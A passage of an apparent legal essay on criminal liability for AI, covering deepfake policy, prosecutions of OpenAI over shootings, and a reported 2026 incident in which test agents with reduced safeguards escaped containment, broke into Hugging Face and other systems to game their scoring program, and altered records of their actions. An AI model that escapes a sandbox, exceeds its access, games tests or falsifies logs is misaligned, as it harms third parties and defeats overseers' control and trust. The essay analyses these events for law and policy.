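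Sachoulidou would leave some gaps open and accept that some cases will have no offender, because convicting somebody without a proven link to the harm would punish them merely for being nearby. Lawmakers can use the doctrine of permissible risk, under which society tolerates the danger that remains after everyone has taken proper care, as it does with cars. It is hard to decide how much risk to permit while AI systems are still new. Companies may also help write the technical standards that define proper care, and would then have an interest in making them cheap to meet.

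Sachoulidou's other option, which she favours, is new regulation that could include "endangerment" offences. These would punish, for instance, releasing a system that can go on learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards, whether or not it harms anyone. Prosecutors would no longer have to trace a particular injury to a particular decision. She concedes that such offences could discourage useful development and criminalise too much.

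An offence of this kind still seems better than the strict liability for users that Krook suggests for well-known risks. Newspapers have reported on agents that hack booking systems, so the risk is arguably well known, and strict liability could make someone like Andrew a criminal for typing a question. Unlike the company that supplied the agent, he could not have inspected it or changed how it was built. Criminal law is probably unnecessary for a lost place in a gym class, because the gym can repair its software and give the other customer the place back.

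### From AI in general to deepfakes

The Council of Europe has been working on these questions since 2018. Its page on Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law describes a drafting committee that began work in 2021 on an instrument focused on automated driving. The task later became much broader. According to a Council of Europe discussion paper, the committee was to draft, by the end of 2025, a legal instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI in general.

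According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026), the working group met on 18 December 2025 to consider a study of the questionnaire replies and concluded that the subject was too broad for a single legal instrument. It decided to concentrate on deepfakes, the issue that worried member states most. In February 2026 a majority chose to write a Recommendation, which does not bind states, instead of a treaty. The group discussed a first draft in May and agreed to extend it from sexually explicit images to intimate images more generally. It planned to review a revised draft section by section in October.

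The choice reflects the cases that governments are seeing. Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, reports that half of the states that replied to the 2025 questionnaire knew of investigations or court cases involving AI, and that almost 80% of the reported offences concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. People commit nearly all such offences deliberately, so there is little doubt about whose act it was. The negligence dilemma is still left to each state's courts and legislature.

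## When a chatbot advises someone who commits a crime

Some people now talk to a chatbot before carrying out a mass shooting. The chatbot cannot be an accomplice, because it is not a legal person. Its provider could be one if the provider's conduct meets the ordinary test for complicity, the rule that makes a helper guilty of someone else's crime. Florida is investigating whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, met that test before a shooting in April 2025.

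### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. The charges are still unproved because his trial will not begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

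The television station WPTV reports that OpenAI learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was the suspect's, and gave the information to the police. The chat records became public about a year later. In the hours before the attack, the user had asked about suicide, the campus and how the country would react to a shooting there. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened an investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026.

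On 21 April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that his investigation into OpenAI had become a criminal one. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also subpoenaed organisation charts and a list of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Prosecutors already had the ChatGPT conversations, so they were seeking evidence of what people inside the company knew and decided.

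OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers, that the information was widely available on the internet, and that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports this reply and adds that Uthmeier, whom the governor had appointed, was running for election to the post that November.

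The widow of one of the men killed sued OpenAI in May (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). On 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to the public, including children. The ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

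Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints, which share long identical passages. None of these suits requires proof that OpenAI took part in a murder. The criminal investigation was still open in September, and prosecutors had not charged OpenAI by early December 2026.

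### Did OpenAI help?

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out, if someone commits or attempts the crime. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the defendant must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something that was intended to encourage, assist or advise the offender, and that did so.

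If a gunman put his questions to a friend who had guessed the plan, the friend's answers would count as help even if every one of them was in the public library. OpenAI's point about public information is therefore weak on the conduct element. It is stronger on fault, because a question with an ordinary answer gives less warning of what the person asking it intends.

Because the advice came from a program, prosecutors would also have to show that its replies were OpenAI's own acts. Civil courts have not found that step difficult. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice that its website's chatbot gave to a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". But the passenger only had to show that the airline was careless. A criminal court could accept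 that the chatbot's words were OpenAI's and still ask whether anyone at the company had a guilty mind.

### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

OpenAI knew that some of its users would ask about violence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether such general knowledge is enough to make a company liable for aiding and abetting an attack. A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack. The family said the companies had known for years that the group was using their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

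The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated the group as they treated a billion other users, and their relationship with it was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Failing to remove bad users did not count as taking part in their acts. The Court said the result could differ if a firm provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would amount to helping them.

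*Taamneh* was a civil case under a federal statute, so it does not bind a Florida court applying the state's criminal law. As an analogy, it favours OpenAI on the question of knowledge, because ChatGPT was open to Ikner on the same terms as to everyone else. It helps the company less on conduct, because "passive" poorly describes a chatbot that wrote individual replies to the man accused of this shooting. The family in *Taamneh*, by contrast, did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms at all.

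Evidence that OpenAI knew of the particular crime would have to come from its records. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in another suit over the same shooting, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. A company's knowledge is normally that of its employees. If a human reviewer had read and understood the messages before the attack, a prosecutor could say that OpenAI knew. If an automated filter had flagged the conversation and nobody had reviewed it, OpenAI would have had the information without any employee knowing it.

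Prosecutors could argue that ChatGPT's processing of the messages should count as OpenAI's knowledge, as a shop assistant's understanding would count as the shop's. But OpenAI would then know everything that hundreds of millions of people type, including the plots of their novels. American courts sometimes combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved that approach for a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. However, each piece of information in that case was known to at least one person, and combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention that none of them had.

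Intent is the hardest element for Florida to prove. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. OpenAI had a financial interest in having users, since it "collected the subscription," as Uthmeier put it, but it earned nothing more if the attack succeeded. By contrast, the mail-order drug wholesaler in *Direct Sales* profited as a doctor kept buying far more morphine than any legitimate practice could use.

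English law would make prosecution somewhat easier. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will help. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person wanted the crime to happen or that it happened. An employee who read an attacker's messages, believed them and deliberately kept the service running could be at risk, but one who thought the messages were probably fantasy would not be.

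On the facts made public so far, OpenAI looks unlikely to be convicted under Florida's existing rule. Uthmeier seems to recognise that knowledge and intent would be hard to prove. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) quotes him asking how aware executives were of the crimes and "What intentionality was there?"

### Platform immunity and free speech

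OpenAI could also argue that federal law bars the case. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The section does not affect federal criminal law, but it overrides state laws that conflict with it, so it can bar a state prosecution. If Ikner had found the same material in a stranger's post on a forum, Section 230 would probably have protected the forum.

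Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating the content. A chatbot composes its replies, so OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT's replies merely repackage what other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in another case in 2023 that text generated by AI would not be protected, but his remark was not a ruling. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida congressman, has cited the shooting as a reason to repeal section 230. Repeal might change little here, because the section may not cover ChatGPT's answers.

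The free-speech defence is harder to assess. The First Amendment protects much dangerous information, including books about weapons and detective novels that describe workable murder methods, but not speech that is itself part of a crime, such as telling a burglar when the owners will be out. The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had followed a published manual for hit men, and his victims' families sued the publisher. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

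Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that it was. The case was about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The widow suing over the Florida State shooting told a federal court in October that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

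A First Amendment defence would add little in a prosecution for complicity. The charge would fail unless Florida proved that OpenAI meant the shooting to happen, and the First Amendment would not protect the company if Florida did prove that. The defence would matter much more under a law that did not require intent.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company had not told the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. After the attack, OpenAI said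 it had banned the account but had not seen the credible and imminent risk that its policy required for contacting the police.

This case tests the company's knowledge better than the Florida one, because people at OpenAI had looked at the account. The province sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation rests on what OpenAI whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it.

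*B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that a single call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have stopped the attack. That is difficult to prove because the account was flagged eight months before the shooting, and the province would have to show what officers would have found then and what they could lawfully have done.

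On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company's main argument is that it does not have the special duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

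OpenAI is right that *Tarasoff* fits poorly. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the threat, and that case concerned a threat to one particular woman. The plaintiffs may do better with the rule that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care. OpenAI had a team that reviewed dangerous conversations and a standard for calling the police, so a court could find that it had taken on that job.

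OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals weaken the plaintiffs' claim that the company aided and abetted her, though the replies ChatGPT did give matter more. The refusals may hurt the company on the duty to warn, since so many to one user suggest that it had plenty to notice. Outsiders may soon be able to judge the conversations for themselves. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), but days before the company's motion a federal judge refused to keep the conversations entirely secret and allowed only narrow redactions.

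Even if OpenAI should have called the police, staying silent would not by itself make it an accomplice. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to prevent a crime counts as complicity only if the person had a legal duty to prevent it and wanted it to happen. A company that breached a duty to warn would normally be liable for damages.

### Should providers have to report users?

American law does not generally require anyone to report a crime that somebody else is planning, but online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house. They do not have to search for it. A federal statute also allows them to hand over messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, so OpenAI could have called the police in 2025 without a court order.

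The European Union goes further by requiring hosting services, under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is not settled, because the Act was written for companies that store what their users post.

On 3 December 2026 a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked AI companies to act without waiting for legislation. Its letters went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, with 21 signatures, including those of all five New York City district attorneys. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) lists the group's requests:

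- chatbots should not give out information that could facilitate gun violence;
- a user who combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent should trigger a "crisis protocol" that rephrasing or role-play cannot switch off;
- humans should review high-risk conversations about firearms;
- companies should refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams;
- companies should publish their firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them.

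The letters have no legal force. They point out that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to hurt someone.

The difficulty with a reporting duty is that it would catch many innocent people. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning a serious attack. An automated filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would find 450 planners and flag about 500,000 other people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept all the planners, the police would receive 450 correct reports and 5,000 mistaken ones, so about one report in twelve would be right. The reviewers would also have read the conversations of half a million strangers, many of them looking for help.

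Even if only one report in twelve is correct, investigating them might be a good use of police time if it could prevent a massacre. That proportion depends heavily on where the company sets its threshold for reporting, which is an argument for a rule that covers only the clearest cases, such as a stated plan with a target. The redacted logs should help to show whether Van Rootselaar's conversations met such a test.

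A duty that begins when a company "knows" something also gives companies a reason not to look. OpenAI is in trouble over Tumbler Ridge partly because it had a safety team that noticed. A firm with no such team could truthfully say it knew nothing. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a reasonable system of review. But if the government makes a company search private messages, a court may treat the search as the government's own and exclude what it finds as unconstitutionally obtained unless there was a warrant.

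### The law Florida's attorney general wants

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), liability could reach any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Nobody had drafted a bill then, and legislators will not consider one before their regular session in March 2027 unless the governor calls them back early.

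The proposal would make the company answerable for its chatbot's replies, so prosecutors would no longer have to argue, as they must in the existing case, about whether those replies are the company's acts. It would not apply to the Florida State shooting, because a legislature cannot make past conduct criminal.

Uthmeier's office did not say what level of knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove under the proposed law, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* adds that it is unclear how anyone would decide whether a platform had "participated" in a crime. If the law kept the present requirement of intent, it would add new penalties but would not make a case like this one much easier to win. If it dropped the fault requirement altogether, a company could be guilty because its chatbot answered a harmless-looking question from a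 man who later shot someone.

Such a law would probably raise a First Amendment problem if courts accept that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state may not convict someone of making threats without proving at least recklessness, because people afraid of prosecution would otherwise hold back lawful speech too. A chatbot company afraid of prosecution would have a similar reason to make its product refuse too much.

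Recklessness would be the most defensible standard for a new offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew its system was giving this kind of help to people who appeared dangerous and consciously chose not to change it. The internal policies that Florida has subpoenaed would then be central evidence, whereas under the present rule they can show at most what OpenAI knew.

The word "distributes" would also need a careful definition. The operator of a website that offers open-weight models for download distributes them, but does not see what users ask them and cannot change a copy already downloaded. The operator could not have refused the gunman's questions or warned the police about them.

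## When an AI agent breaks in without being told to

In the Florida case, a person carried out the shooting, whatever ChatGPT contributed to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. A human hacker who did the same would almost certainly face charges.

### What happened and what OpenAI knew

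To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research model. In the test, agents exploit security flaws in practice software. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards. It did so because testers learn little about hacking ability from a model that refuses to hack. But OpenAI was then relying on a closed test environment to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

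The environment failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, which later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that nobody told the models to attack the company. Their task was to get the highest score they could.

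OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes these dates from OpenAI's report of 26 August. California's later lawsuit cites OpenAI as saying that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In neither account did anyone at OpenAI know about the attack while it was happening.

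The company had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. In its report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods.

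OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as honest work. They also altered records of what they had done, which would be strong evidence of a guilty mind in a human defendant.

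The outside review covered only 7 to 13 July. Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, add that the reviewers at first had two days, later extended to six, and that the review did not cover the staff decisions that let the testing continue. Those decisions matter most to a prosecutor, because any case against the company would depend on what its people knew and chose to do.

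### The disclosures that followed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that its models had got into the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the American law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration". Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected.

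Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to a report carried by SHOOTonline. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) says Google's models have also carried out such hacks. By late September it was public that OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government websites. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took data from those sites. Agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May, but this became public only after July.

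The list is probably incomplete. Frazier and colleagues note that American companies have no general duty to disclose such events, and that the state laws on reporting AI incidents probably do not cover them.

### The clauses of the American hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet, and it has several offences that might fit an intrusion like this one:

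| Clause of section 1030 | Fault required for the access | What else the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional | The defendant obtained information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing, with intent to defraud | The defendant obtained something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | None, but the defendant must knowingly send code or commands | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless damage |
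| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | Damage and loss, without any fault as to either |

Most of clause (a)(2) is easy to prove. Hugging Face had not given the agents permission, and the private code they downloaded is information. The hard part is proving that the access was intentional. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish people who clearly mean to enter someone else's files, but not mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. Even on the worst reading of OpenAI's conduct, its staff were careless about where their agents might go. Nobody has produced evidence that any of them meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

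Clause (a)(4) also requires intent to defraud, and it is hard to see whom OpenAI intended to defraud when the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program in OpenAI's own test.

The federal version of the innocent-agent rule, section 2(b) of the criminal code, makes anyone who "willfully causes" an act guilty as a principal if the act would be an offence had they done it themselves. A court could use the rule to treat an AI agent's access as a person's, but because of the word "willfully" it would not cover a company whose agents entered systems it never meant them to enter.

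The Justice Department's charging policy, which CyberScoop quotes, is at least as demanding. Prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, at the time of the intrusion, the "facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". OpenAI learned of the attack on 20 July. The case would be very different if an engineer had seen it on 12 July and let it run to see how far the agents could get.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline to charge good-faith security research, but that would not help OpenAI much. The exemption covers people who examine a system to find and fix its flaws while taking care to avoid harm. OpenAI was examining its own models, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

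### Whether recklessness is enough

Cohen and colleagues argue that clause (a)(5)(B) "already contains a built-in recklessness standard". They suggest a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by taking a hacking model, deliberately switching off its safeguards and leaving it some connection to the outside world.

The argument applies recklessness to the wrong part of the offence. The clause covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's network just to look around. He realises that his scanning software might crash a server, runs it anyway and crashes one. He is guilty under this clause, even though he hoped the server wouldn't crash, because he intended to access the network. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether the agents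 would get into other people's computers, but the clause does not make recklessness about access an offence.

Clause (a)(5)(C) confirms this reading. It requires intentional access but no fault as to damage and loss. If careless access were enough, an engineer who mistyped an address and crashed a stranger's server would be a criminal.

The offence is entering a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI had every right to let its agents attack the practice targets. A prosecutor therefore could not save the theory by arguing that OpenAI did intend access, because its agents were there to break into computers and it should not matter that they chose the wrong ones.

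Whether the agents caused damage would also be disputed. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file impairs neither. Running unauthorised code on 41 servers and taking control of one probably counts as damage, but prosecutors would need to prove what the agents changed. The money Hugging Face spent investigating the attack counts as loss, which clause (a)(5)(B) does not mention.

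If Congress did remove the requirement of intentional access, there would be a serious case against OpenAI. It would depend on whether its staff were aware of the risk and whether the risk was justified. Testing dangerous abilities is a good justification for reducing safeguards, but a much weaker one for continuing after agents have reached the internet without permission. However, the alert of 27 June concerned activity in OpenAI's own network, and the staff who let the test continue may not have considered the risk of an attack on another company. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down the risk assessment behind every such decision. That is sensible advice, but the record would also prove that somebody was aware of the risk.

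### A worm and a software update

Cohen and colleagues rely on two older cases in which software did harm that its owner had not planned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student. In November 1988 he had released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without doing harm, and he tried to limit how often the worm copied itself onto the same machine. He misjudged the rate, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed or crashed. He received three years' probation, a fine and 400 hours of community service.

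Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied only to the access. That reading is bad for a defendant who breaks in on purpose and causes more harm than expected, but it helps OpenAI, because the offence still depends on intentional access.

The case helps prosecutors on the conduct element. Morris gave the worm no further directions after releasing it, and it spread to machines he had never heard of, but the court still treated its entries as his. An AI agent's independence therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a court from attributing its access to the person who launched it. However, Morris had built the worm to guess passwords and get into computers on which he had no account, whereas OpenAI built agents that could break in and then tried, inadequately, to confine them.

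In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A.* (2021), a Porsche owner sued over a remote software update that had damaged his car's system. A federal court in Georgia held that he had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires, though Porsche had not wanted to damage its customers' cars. The ruling came early in a civil case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The case is also closer to *Morris* than to Hugging Face, since Porsche picked the cars and sent them the update.

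A third case involves an actual AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged into Amazon customers' accounts and shopped for them with their consent. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, reports that a court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The judge applied the ordinary rules on computer access and did not ask whether a human had directed each login. But Perplexity knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, because it had carried on after Amazon told it to stop.

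### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing at the end of September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on events involving OpenAI that summer, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm is right about the conduct. If 700 employees had spent two and a half days inside another company's servers and then doctored the logs, existing law would clearly cover it. OpenAI would be in serious trouble too, because American courts attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This creates an awkward incentive to give tasks to software, because a company is then safer from prosecution than if it had used staff, even if the software does exactly what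 the staff would have done.

But under the current statute, a prosecutor would have to prove criminal intent, and the substitution assumes it. An employee can intend a crime, and the law can attribute that intent to the company. Calling the agents employees therefore assumes 700 people with criminal intent. Without that assumption, prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had it.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not be looking at a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Bailey helped write the department's policy on security researchers, so he knows how its prosecutors read the law. He also doubted that amending the Act would help, because such statutes are supposed to apply to any technology. That second point is less convincing, because Congress could add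 an offence of recklessly letting software break into other people's computers, which would cover worms as well as agents without mentioning AI.

Alston & Bird reaches much the same view through three scenarios. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, the user's guilt depends on how foreseeable the break-in was and whether the user's choice amounts to knowing participation. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, intent is very difficult to prove. The firm adds that this conclusion assumes no earlier incidents, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change it. OpenAI's case has both, so it falls between the second and third scenarios.

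### Does repetition create knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company to suffer such an event could say it did not know what its models might do. After "a second or third or fourth" incident, Kajunju argues, a company that lets it happen again does so knowingly. By August METR had already collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

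CyberScoop expects the companies to reply that nothing they did shows an attempt to commit a crime or to authorise access without permission. They could add that many of these incidents, such as an agent faking a test result, were not break-ins.

An invented example shows why the argument is hard to settle. Suppose that one test run in 1,000 ends with an agent breaking into a stranger's computer, and that a company does 5,000 runs a year. The company is practically certain that at least one intrusion will happen during the year, because the chance is more than 99%. But the chance in any particular run is only 0.1%, and nobody can say beforehand whose computer it would be.

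In criminal law, knowledge has usually meant knowledge of the particular act. A firm that builds dozens of skyscrapers can be fairly sure that a worker will eventually die on one of its sites, but that does not make it guilty of knowingly killing anyone. The *Taamneh* ruling on Twitter treated general knowledge in a similar way. So Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge, and is weaker still for the intention that clause (a)(2) requires. The argument would be much stronger if a company learned that one particular set-up had let agents out, changed nothing and ran the same test again.

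Wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but that is not a deliberate step, and the Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough. A company that switched off its alerts because it did not want to know would be at greater legal risk. Even then, wilful blindness would establish only knowledge, while the statute requires intention.

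### The executive order and British law

Seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking statute against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The section mentions people "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

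A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can create a federal crime, and Alston & Bird correctly notes that the order does not widen the Act. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's wording also seems to describe a person who sends an agent to do something unlawful. The order makes prosecution more likely for an American equivalent of the Leeds caller who uses an agent to steal passwords, but it adds little to a case against OpenAI.

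Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. A person commits the section 1 offence only if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access, and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya thinks this would not cover what OpenAI did, and sees a potential gap where the complaint is that a company was reckless or negligent in containing its system.

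Section 3 looks more promising because it covers a person who is reckless about impairing a computer, and it expressly includes causing an act as well as doing it. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. As in the American clause (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the harm but not for the entry. The Australian offence at issue with Andrew's gym agent also requires intention, so a prosecution over the government websites is unlikely unless somebody at OpenAI knew.

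Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to claim ignorance, which is probably true in a civil court. In a British criminal court, a company could admit that it had read about the Hugging Face incident and still deny that it knew its own agents were in someone else's network.

### Subpoenas and civil suits

By early December 2026 no criminal charge over the Hugging Face intrusion had become public. State officials and private groups had mostly used laws that don't require a guilty mind. On 3 August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In the passage quoted by City & State PA (2026), they wrote that the company may have broken state and federal laws, such as consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Alabama sent a subpoena later that month.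 Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, opened an investigation in the autumn (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, calling the decisions before the attack "reckless" and asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

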